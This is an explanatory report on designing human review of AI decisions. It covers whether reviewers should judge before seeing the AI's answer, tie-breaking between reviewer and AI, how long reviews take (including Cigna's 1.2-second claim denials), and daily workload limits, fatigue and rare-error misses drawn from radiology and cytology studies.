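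*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the AI's answer. In the experiment, 150 participants read witness statements and rated the probability that defendants were guilty as high, medium or low. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were initially right, but only 43% were right after seeing the AI's answer. This wasn't significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the AI's answer first. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first switched to or kept the AI's answer, but another 32 finished with "medium", which was also wrong.

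A trial mentioned earlier slightly favours showing the AI's answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first. That difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so physicians were usually right to follow it.

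| Experiment | AI wrong: judged first | AI wrong: saw AI first | All cases: judged first | All cases: saw AI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (all forcing conditions) | 27% | 8% | 57% | 56% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 66% | 62% | 90% | 91% |
| Agudo and colleagues (first experiment) | 43% | 34% | not reported | not reported |
| Schlicker and colleagues (last block) | 52% | 65% | not reported | not reported |
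| Everett and colleagues | not reported | not reported | 82% | 85% |

### Why the results differ

Judging first protects the reviewer's initial judgement from the AI's influence, but it doesn't help the reviewer work out who is right if the AI disagrees. Similarly, in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, different displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones.

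How people respond to a disagreement depends partly on their confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles and then saw an AI's answers. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by 42%. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, and those who judged first changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. The heart-sound participants deferred to the AI more readily, perhaps because nearly half had no professional experience and, on average, they rated their skill at listening to hearts as 3 out of 5.

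Reviewers' beliefs about the AI probably matter too. The heart-sound participants had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, whereas Agudo and colleagues gave no accuracy figure. An organisation that quotes an accuracy figure should use a recent one from its own cases, because an old test result can lead reviewers to abandon a correct judgement.

Sticking with a first judgement isn't always right either. Suppose loan officers get 10% of applications wrong without AI, the AI gets 3% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. The officers and the AI will disagree on about 124 of every 1,000 applications, and the AI will be right in 97 of those. Officers who never change their minds will get those 97 wrong even after seeing the right answer.

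### Letting a second person settle disagreements

When the first reviewer and the AI disagree, an organisation can ask someone else to resolve the disagreement instead of asking the reviewer to reconsider. Many breast-screening programmes do this when the two radiologists who read a mammogram disagree. An AI can replace one of the two readers, as in the eye-photograph study described earlier.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used more than 41,000 judgements from earlier experiments to compare giving a person the AI's advice with having a person and the AI judge each case independently. If the two agreed, their answer stood. Otherwise, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer decided. In all ten datasets, independent judgement was more accurate than AI advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

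The improvement came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the AI's advice directly switched to the correct answer in 34% of these cases, while an independent second person sided with the AI in 71%. Tie-breaking did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People who received the advice directly kept their correct answer in 80% of these cases, while the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47%. Tie-breaking still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

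If a is the AI's accuracy, h is each person's accuracy and their errors are unrelated, the accuracy of a yes-or-no decision with a tie-breaker is

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. With loan officers who are right 90% of the time, the results are:

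| AI accuracy | Cases needing a second officer | Accuracy after tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 12% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 18% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 42% | 91.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 90.0% |
| 0% | 90% | 81.0% |

By this formula, tie-breaking is more accurate than a single unaided officer whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With these officers, it is also more accurate than the AI alone until the AI's accuracy reaches about 98.8%. Real results will usually be worse, because the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

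Tie-breaking also needs more staff, because between 22% and 49% of cases in the ten datasets needed a second person. But *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) found that tie-breaking used 28–44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote among people, and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. It therefore looks most attractive where two people already judge every case. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best reviewers as tie-breakers, since they would see only the disputed cases.

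These results were calculated from people's past answers, so they don't show how reviewers would behave in a working system. A tie-breaker who knows that every case is a dispute might be more careful, or might guess what the AI said. To keep the second judgement independent, the screen should hide both earlier answers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw the first reader's marks, so they could be anchored even when they didn't know whether a radiologist or an AI had made the marks.

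### Showing the AI's answer only when it disagrees

A less time-consuming option is to have one reviewer judge first and see the AI's answer only if it conflicts with theirs. The reviewer then isn't interrupted when there is nothing to reconsider. Fogliato and colleagues mention this as a possible design but didn't test it.

The German mammography alerts worked in a similar way. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, while the veterinary radiologists changed 5% of conflicting diagnoses. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but reviewers may take interruptions more seriously if they are rare and usually worth their attention.

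The German alerts also worked in only one direction: they could prompt a radiologist to reconsider an all-clear, but not a suspicion that the AI's result contradicted. A lender that wanted to catch both wrong approvals and wrong refusals would need alerts for both. As with unmarked images, the absence of an alert could reassure reviewers when they and the AI had made the same mistake.

### What a first judgement is good for

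Recording a first judgement is useful even if it doesn't improve the final decision, because it provides the unaided error rate that the second standard of success requires. It also shows whether a wrong final decision was the reviewer's own mistake or the result of deferring to the AI. A radiologist who missed a cancer in the first reading may need practice with images, while one who spotted it and then deferred to the AI may need different advice about the software.

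First judgements can also reveal that an AI is failing. In the loan example, if the AI's accuracy dropped from 97% to 60%, disagreements would rise from 12% to 42% of cases. A manager could see this in the records within days, even if individual officers, like most of the heart-sound participants, noticed nothing. Schlicker and colleagues add that judging first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though their experiment didn't test this.

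Judging first may take longer, but the evidence is mixed. In the veterinary study, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Everett and colleagues found that cases took 57 seconds longer when physicians judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the six participants who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

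All six of those participants were in the group that judged first, which suggests that busy reviewers may skip the first judgement or enter a careless one to reach the AI's answer sooner. Reviewers who judge first may also like the AI less. The veterinary radiologists who judged first found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its answers from the start.

### Keeping the two judgements independent

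The AI shouldn't see the reviewer's answer before producing its own. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's reasoning affects AI diagnoses, using 21 versions of AI models and 61 published cases. Each model received a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, along with instructions to do its own analysis. On average, the models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 30 points, while Gemini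 3 Pro's barely changed. Even with a model that is little affected, it is safer to run the AI on the case alone and save its answer before the system receives the reviewer's.

The reviewer also shouldn't be able to guess the AI's answer. On the loan screen in the previous section, the "reason for review" shows that the AI recommends refusal, so the lender would have to hide that line as well as the AI's answer, calculation, confidence and warning. If officers reviewed only refusals, they would still know what the AI had decided, so the lender would also need to include some applications that the AI had approved.

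Asking reviewers to judge before they see the AI's answer is probably too much work for every case. A lender or hospital could instead do this for a random tenth of cases and show the AI's answer immediately on the rest. It would still learn how well its reviewers do unaided and, once it knew enough of the correct answers, which order led to better final decisions.

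## How long does one review take?

A review can take anywhere from a few seconds to half an hour, depending on what the reviewer has to check. Radiologists often read a screening mammogram in under a minute, but a scan of the bowel can take them 30 minutes. An organisation therefore can't rely on review times from someone else's process. It has to list the checks it wants, time them, and measure how many errors reviewers catch in that time.

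### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In the best-known example of very short reviews, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. That adds up to about 100 hours of work. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate.

The software behind these denials, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, a doctor signs a denial. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

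Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. PxDx made it cheap to deny them instead. By the selection rule, a claim isn't worth reviewing if the review costs more than it saves, but the rule doesn't determine whether the insurer should pay or deny an unreviewed claim.

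One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, even though it had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor presumably spent more than 1.2 seconds on the case, so extra time alone didn't correct the mistake.

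Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool for sorting codes and involves no AI. The company said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients have had them, and automatically pays 94% of the claims. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code.

Much of both accounts can be true. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, Cigna paid about 4.7 million others automatically. Whether the software counts as AI matters little here. A doctor can perhaps confirm in 1.2 seconds that two codes don't match, but can't judge in that time whether a particular patient needed the test.

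Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. Judge Dale Drozd wrote that doctors allegedly couldn't oversee the PxDx algorithm if they spent 1.2 seconds on each request. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used PxDx. But the patients' plans promised a decision by a medical director, and Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) quotes Drozd's view that it isn't enough if "a medical director pushes the button".

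At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Three of the six patients couldn't pursue their complaints about PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that their claims hadn't gone through it.

The case has not been decided, and the trial date is 30 November 2027. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, both sides proposed a schedule that would give them until March 2027 to argue over whether the two remaining patients can represent others in a class action. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

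### Four minutes for a prior authorization

Cigna's doctors also decide whether to approve expensive treatments in advance, which is called prior authorization. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes internal spreadsheets from early 2022 that gave each type of case a "handle time": four minutes for a prior authorization, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and between two and five for most drug requests. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, and others said they were the longest a doctor should take.

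Day read patients' records and looked up guidelines, and cleared fewer cases than many colleagues. She found that one nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn baby's, and that another had written "neck" when the patient had injured a hip. In a third case, Cigna had refused to pay for a test because it considered the test unnecessary for someone with a sexually transmitted disease, but the patient had toenail fungus. A doctor can find errors like these only by comparing the nurse's summary with the record, which may take more than four minutes if the record is long. Day's managers told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

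Cigna said it doesn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp denials and that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. It also said approving a request is quicker than denying it, but another former Cigna doctor said denials were quicker because the nurses had already drafted the wording. According to Rucker and Armstrong, Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell her. Without that figure, it's hard to judge whether four minutes was enough.

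It matters a lot whether 4 minutes was an average or a limit. Suppose nine requests need 3 minutes each and a tenth needs 13, so the average is 4. If 4 minutes becomes the limit, the tenth request gets less than a third of the time it needs, and the average falls to 3.1 minutes. If a manager then made 3.1 minutes the limit, the tenth request would get even less time.

Cigna also gave each doctor a monthly score. The reporters could reproduce most of the scores by multiplying a doctor's cases by their handle times and dividing by the hours worked. Under a score like this, a doctor can make up for one long case with several short ones, but a doctor who gets mostly difficult cases will still look slow.

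### What other reviews take

Some of the best measurements come from radiology, where the time depends heavily on what the radiologist has to do. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists read CT scans of the liver without AI. Their median time was 38 seconds when they had to report every lesion and 18 seconds when they had to report only those that might be cancer spreading from the bowel.

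Estimates also depend on how reviews are timed. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) measured how long radiologists took to check CT scans of the bowel for cancer and for polyps, growths that can become cancer. The researchers counted the minutes between a radiologist signing one report and signing the next, leaving out gaps of under 5 or over 60 minutes, so short interruptions counted as reading time. Scans on which radiologists reported no polyps took an average of 17.4 minutes at one hospital and 34.6 at the other. Radiologists also checked other organs on these scans, which may explain part of the difference.

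Reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds in Norway, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. CT scans took much longer in the UK's lung-screening trial, where four radiologists averaged between 7.0 and 12.4 minutes per scan, according to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*.

There are fewer measurements outside radiology. The fraud analysts described earlier took 79 seconds per purchase without a score, and doctors reviewing g-AMIE's notes needed about 40% less time than for a full consultation by text.

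Good public data on how long it takes to review money-laundering alerts and referred loan applications is hard to find. Any average should also be given separately for each type of work. An analyst may close an obvious false alert in minutes but need hours to trace payments through several accounts before reporting a customer, so a single average for both would be of little use to a bank.

### Does AI make reviews shorter?

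AI often shortens reviews, especially of easy cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, found that AI saved an average of 18 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11 seconds on those with cancer. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers took half as long when they used AI, and their diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly.

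| Task | Without AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound (median) | 6 s | 3 s | *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* |
| Liver CT, suspicious lesions only (median) | 18 s | 17 s | *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* |
| Liver CT, every lesion (median) | 38 s | 30 s | *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* |
| Mammogram, junior residents (mean) | 70 s | 50 s | *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* |
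| Mammogram, consultants (mean) | 81 s | 70 s | *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* |

The liver results suggest that AI saves much more time on listing lesions than on judging which ones matter. When radiologists reported only suspicious lesions, AI didn't save time, but it raised the share of cancers they found from 62.5% to 66.8%.

Help from another person can also make reviews faster. In the lung-screening trial, radiologists who could see a trained radiographer's findings read scans 0.1 to 3.8 minutes faster.

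In the German mammography study, Eisemann and colleagues timed only the radiologists who used AI. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those with no tag, and 99 seconds for those that could trigger an alert. The radiologists spread their time unevenly, but we can't tell from these figures how much time the AI saved, because a clearly normal mammogram is probably quick to read anyway.

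When easy cases are quicker to review, automating them saves a smaller share of review time than the share of cases it removes. The German radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. About 59% of the examinations in the AI group were tagged as normal, so the overall mean was roughly 50 seconds. If nobody read the normal ones, the radiologists would save about 46% of their reading time, and the average remaining examination would take 67 seconds. An organisation that automates its easy cases should therefore expect the rest to take longer on average, and shouldn't hold reviewers to the old average.

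### What happens when reviewers hurry

In a 2015 experiment, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 similar scans twice as fast. Together they made 16 major misses in 60 cases at the faster speed and 6 in 60 at normal speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. With so few radiologists, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Hurrying can reduce some kinds of error. In an earlier experiment, 14 radiologists raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time but said they couldn't have kept it up.

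Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. Obaro and colleagues found that radiologists who read bowel scans more slowly than others at the same hospital found more polyps. The effect was small, and the study included only seven radiologists at two hospitals. Comparing the hospitals with each other would have suggested the opposite, because the faster one confirmed polyps in 12.2% of patients and the slower one in 9.5%. That difference may be due to the hospitals having different patients.

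AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that found no clear link between reporting speed and errors. CT reports with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes, and comparable reports without errors took 25.0. This doesn't prove that speed is harmless, because difficult scans probably take longer and lead to more errors, which could hide any benefit from the extra time. The study also included only 27 CT examinations and 30 X-rays.

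The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Obaro and colleagues cite research in which doctors who took less than six minutes to withdraw the camera had detection rates less than half those of slower colleagues. Other research linked longer withdrawal times to fewer cancers after the examination. Many colonoscopy services now use withdrawal time as a quality measure.

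Time pressure can also change how people use AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half the images had a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and made up for some of the harm from hurrying. But about 7% of the time, they gave up a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's answer. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

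Whether reviewers get their time before or after seeing the AI's answer may also matter. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which discusses AI for ambulance crews, cites studies in which people relied more on AI if they had little time to look at the case beforehand. Having enough time after seeing the AI's answer made them less likely to accept it blindly. However, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people under time pressure were faster, and about as accurate, when the AI answered before they did. If reviewers have only seconds, asking them to judge first may therefore not be worth the delay.

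### Setting a time allowance

The lender from the earlier examples could start by listing what a loan officer must do to review a refusal, then timing a few experienced officers. The figures here are invented:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the application, the AI's recommendation and any warning | 0.5 |
| Trace the income to payslips and bank statements | 2.5 |
| Check regular costs and debts | 2 |
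| Read the applicant's letter and look for missing information | 1 |
| Decide and record the reason | 1 |
| Contact the applicant (one case in five) | 15 |

Four cases in five take 7 minutes, and the fifth takes 22 because it includes a 15-minute call to the applicant, so the average is 10. If the lender limited every case to 10 minutes, officers would have only 3 minutes left for the call. They would probably stop calling applicants and lose information that the AI doesn't have. The applicant who had just returned from parental leave would probably still get a refusal.

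This list shows how long the work takes but not how many errors it catches. To measure that, the lender can run a pilot with past cases, some with known errors. It gives officers batches of ten cases and randomly assigns each batch a time limit of 20, 50, 100, 150 or 200 minutes. Officers can divide the time among the cases as they like, and a colleague can play the applicants when officers call them.

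Allocating the times at random is essential. If officers chose their own times, they would spend longer on difficult cases, so extra time could appear to have no effect or even to cause mistakes.

Suppose the pilot gives the catch rates and false override rates below, and an officer's time costs £1 a minute. The last two columns apply the selection rule to the groups of refusals with AI error rates of 4% and 30%:

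| Minutes per case | Catch rate | False override rate | Net gain per review (4% group) | Net gain per review (30% group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 3% | −£4.40 | £77.50 |
| 5 | 35% | 2.5% | £11.00 | £196.25 |
| 10 | 60% | 2% | £28.40 | £343.00 |
| 15 | 68% | 2% | £29.80 | £386.00 |
| 20 | 70% | 2% | £26.40 | £393.00 |

In the 4% group, a two-minute review is worse than no review, and the best allowance is 15 minutes. Going from 15 to 20 minutes would catch another 2% of the errors, which is worth £1.60 per case but costs £5. In the 30% group, the same improvement is worth £12, so 20 minutes is better, and the lender should test longer times. The catch rate always flattens eventually, but how long it is worth continuing a review depends on how risky the cases are.

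The best review length also depends on whether other cases are waiting. In the 4% group, extending a review from 10 minutes to 15 gains only £1.40, while spending 10 minutes on another case gains £28.40. While cases in this group remain unreviewed, the lender should allow 10 minutes for each.

A pilot can show only roughly where the curve flattens. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 35% from one of 60%, the lender needs about 60 known errors at each time allowance. Distinguishing 68% from 70% would take more than 8,000. The pilot's catch rates will probably also be somewhat too high, because officers tend to be more careful when they know they are in a test.

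### Minimum viewing times

A short wait can help, as it did in the meal experiment. But if an organisation locks the "accept" button for, say, a minute, a reviewer can still spend that time reading email or the wrong part of the screen.

People can also take longer and still be misled. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer but tended to accept more of the AI's wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people were slowest when the AI's explanations were extremely persuasive, but their accuracy barely changed. With explanations, they followed more of the AI's wrong predictions. They may have spent the extra time reading the AI's argument instead of checking it.

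Obaro and colleagues propose that radiologists spend at least 20 minutes reading a bowel scan. They based this on how long radiologists at the faster hospital spent on their first scan of the day, which shows that 20 minutes is achievable but not that detection stops improving after 20 minutes.

A minimum time is more useful for finding reviews that were too short to be adequate. If opening the payslips and bank statements takes at least 40 seconds, an officer who accepts a refusal after 10 seconds hasn't checked them. The lender can also record which documents officers open, though opening a document doesn't prove that the officer read it.

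### Choosing the right average

Without AI, the ultrasound readers took a median of 6 seconds per case but a mean of 28 seconds, because a few cases took much longer than the rest. A manager who used the median to plan for 100 cases would allow 10 minutes for about 47 minutes of work. With AI, the mean fell to 9.5 seconds, a much larger saving than the 3-second fall in the median.

The mean can be misleading too. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, two groups of readers had median times of 86 and 115 seconds, but the longest recorded reading was 10,003 seconds, or nearly three hours. The reader may well have left the scan open while doing something else. In a pilot of 100 cases, that one record would add about 100 seconds to the mean.

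The lender should therefore look at the longest cases individually before calculating an average. It should remove time when the officer was away, but keep the time spent on calls, missing documents and second opinions, since these are part of the review.

It should also let officers practise before it times them. The MRI readers' median times fell by 20 seconds in one group and 31 in the other between their first 55 scans and the next 70.

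## How many cases can one person review in a day?

A loan officer who spends ten minutes on each refusal can review about 30 a day. Eight hours of uninterrupted work would allow 48, but reviewers need breaks, and a team with no spare time falls behind when cases arrive in a rush. Reviewers can handle more cases when each one takes less time. For example, American law lets one person screen up to 100 cervical smears a day, or 200 if a machine has picked out the areas to look at.

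### The legal limit for cervical smears

In cervical screening, laboratory specialists called cytotechnologists search slides for abnormal cells that could turn into cancer. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that in the 1980s some laboratories paid cytotechnologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. A newspaper exposé of these "Pap mills" in 1987 helped bring about a federal law the following year.

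The regulation in the eCFR limits each person to examining 100 slides in any 24 hours, across all the laboratories where they work. They must spread the 100 slides over at least eight hours, so someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. Laboratories must not use the maximum as a target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on checks of their past work, and reassess it at least every six months.

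The figure of 100 comes from expert consensus, not an experiment, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an official at the US Food and Drug Administration. PathologyOutlines lists lower daily limits in other countries: 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the UK. New York allows 80 smears a day, or up to 96 for a cytotechnologist with a good record. The state's proposed revisions of August 2026, in *Specialty Requirements by Category* (New York State Department of Health, 2026), appear to raise the limit to 100.

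Personal limits are a good idea, but laboratories have mostly not put them into practice. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that 95–99% of cytotechnologists had the legal maximum as their personal limit. He had also never seen a laboratory discover on its own that someone had screened too many slides, because the paper forms made it hard to compare the number of slides with hours worked. When inspectors find an excess, the laboratory must rescreen everything that person examined that day.

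A bank or insurer could avoid the record-keeping problem because its review software can count cases and hours automatically. Even a generous limit, such as 100 cases a day, would rule out the worst practices. Under that limit, the Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months would have needed 1,210 working days.

### Counting cases that a machine has preselected

Since 2003, American laboratories have used machines that scan each slide and select the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. One system selects 22 areas per slide for a cytotechnologist to review. If the cytotechnologist finds nothing wrong in them, they classify the slide as negative. Otherwise, they examine the whole slide.

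Laboratories disagreed about how to count these slides until the FDA issued a rule in 2010. Gutierrez translates it into minutes by dividing an eight-hour day by 100 slides:

| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts as | Time this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the areas the machine selected | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| The selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

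The last row is the most useful for other kinds of AI review. Checking an AI's selection and then reviewing the whole case takes longer than reviewing the whole case from the start, so a case that needs both should count for more toward the reviewer's daily limit.

The same rule now covers AI. Under the instructions for Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), a review of the AI's image gallery counts as half a slide, so one person can do 200 a day. In the company's study, the median review times of 12 cytologists ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. A single limit can't suit both the fastest and the slowest of them, because 200 reviews would take the fastest about two and a half hours and the slowest more than eight hours without breaks.

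Hologic found no link between cytologists' speed and accuracy, but this is weak evidence that speed is harmless. Hologic compared 12 cytologists with each other rather than asking any of them to speed up, so the fast ones may simply have been more skilled. In addition, more than 30% of the slides were abnormal, far more than a screening laboratory normally receives.

Gutierrez proposed giving each cytotechnologist individual weights, starting from the median times in a study of 102 people and updating them from the person's last two to four weeks of work. This could give people who rush smaller weights and therefore a higher limit. The proposal reduces this risk by keeping everyone's weights within a fixed range. An organisation that copied it should also raise a reviewer's limit only if their catch rate has not fallen.

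### Why the profession advised a lower number

In 2011, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per cytotechnologist, using the official count. Elsheikh (2015) explains the reasons. The machines' original limits were based on hourly speeds measured in trials and extrapolated to a full day, so no cytotechnologist had actually screened at the daily rate. The calculations also left out breaks, fatigue, and the time spent checking patients' histories and entering results.

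Later studies tested higher workloads directly. In two of them, one led by Elsheikh, three cytotechnologists each gradually increased their daily number of slides over several weeks. Above 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each selected area, examined fewer whole slides and missed more abnormal ones. These were tiny studies, but a review of other research found a similar pattern. The machine helped cytotechnologists find more high-grade abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day, and not at higher workloads. (These studies counted every slide as 1, whether or not the cytotechnologist examined all of it.)

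In most of the missed cases, the machine had selected the area containing the abnormal cells, but the reviewer looked at it too quickly to recognise them.

The official count can hide this kind of rushing because it lets cytotechnologists screen more slides when they examine fewer of them in full. Suppose a cytotechnologist examines 20% of slides in full. Each slide then counts as 0.7 on average, so the legal limit allows about 143 slides a day and the recommended limit of 70 allows 100. If the share examined in full drops to 3%, the average count falls to 0.53 and the legal limit allows about 189 slides. To address this, the task force recommended that cytotechnologists examine at least 15% of slides in full, or twice the share that turn out abnormal if that is higher.

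It also recommended at most seven hours of screening a day, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch in an eight-hour shift. People shouldn't spend the breaks on data entry or other laboratory work.

### Fatigue and repeated alerts

A long day can tire reviewers even if each case gets enough time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 was typical. This example can't show that tiredness caused the error, because reading 162 cases in a day also leaves little time for each. The smear studies have the same problem, because participants who screened more slides also spent less time on each selected area.

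Reviewers need more time per case if haste causes their errors, but breaks and shorter shifts if tiredness does. Giving tired reviewers more time per case late in the afternoon may achieve little.

Repeated alerts cause a different problem called habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that rarely means anything. In the money-laundering example, about 97% of the alerts were false, so an analyst who handles 40 a day would see no real ones on about 30% of days. Closing the alert is nearly always correct, and the analyst may never find out when it was wrong, so they learn to close alerts quickly. The bank has to remove some of the useless alerts or combine several alerts about one customer into a single case, because more breaks won't fix this problem.

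People can take alerts seriously when they are rare, though. The German radiologists accepted almost half of their mammography alerts, which appeared for fewer than 1 in 100 women.

### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

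Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in a single session of about three hours.

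| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the later session found 7 of the 15 cancers that the hospital's normal process had missed, so those cancers were visible. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but it fits the usual explanation that people need stronger evidence before they report something they rarely see.

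The two conditions differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and a false alarm wouldn't send a healthy woman for more tests, so they had less reason to avoid one. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would, if anything, try harder with apparently real patients. They also point out that the ideal experiment is impossible because doctors would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer.

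For a reviewer of AI decisions, the rare target is the AI's mistake. As the AI improves, its mistakes become rarer and each one becomes harder to catch, even without complacency. Choosing cases by risk makes mistakes more common among the high-risk cases but even rarer among the low-risk ones, as with cancers in the low-scoring mammograms of the Swedish trial. The effect may not appear in every task, since people in the galaxy experiment did worse on the more common type.

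Pilots also take more time when errors are rare. The lender in the previous section needed about 60 known errors for each time allowance it wanted to test. If half the test cases contain errors, 120 cases are enough, which takes 20 hours at ten minutes each. But the officers might catch a much larger share of errors than they would in a normal week. With a realistic error rate of 4%, the lender needs 1,500 cases and 250 hours. A reasonable compromise is to compare time allowances on cases where half contain errors, then run a realistic test with fewer than 1,500 cases to see how far the catch rate drops.

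Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of the resulting misses if given the chance. Letting reviewers reopen the last few cases they closed would take almost no extra time or money.

### A trial that found no decline

The best evidence that reviewers can keep up their performance comes from English breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram, usually working through the same batch in the same order. If attention fades, both will be least alert for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested having the second reader work through the batch backwards, so that each woman has a better chance of at least one fresh reader.

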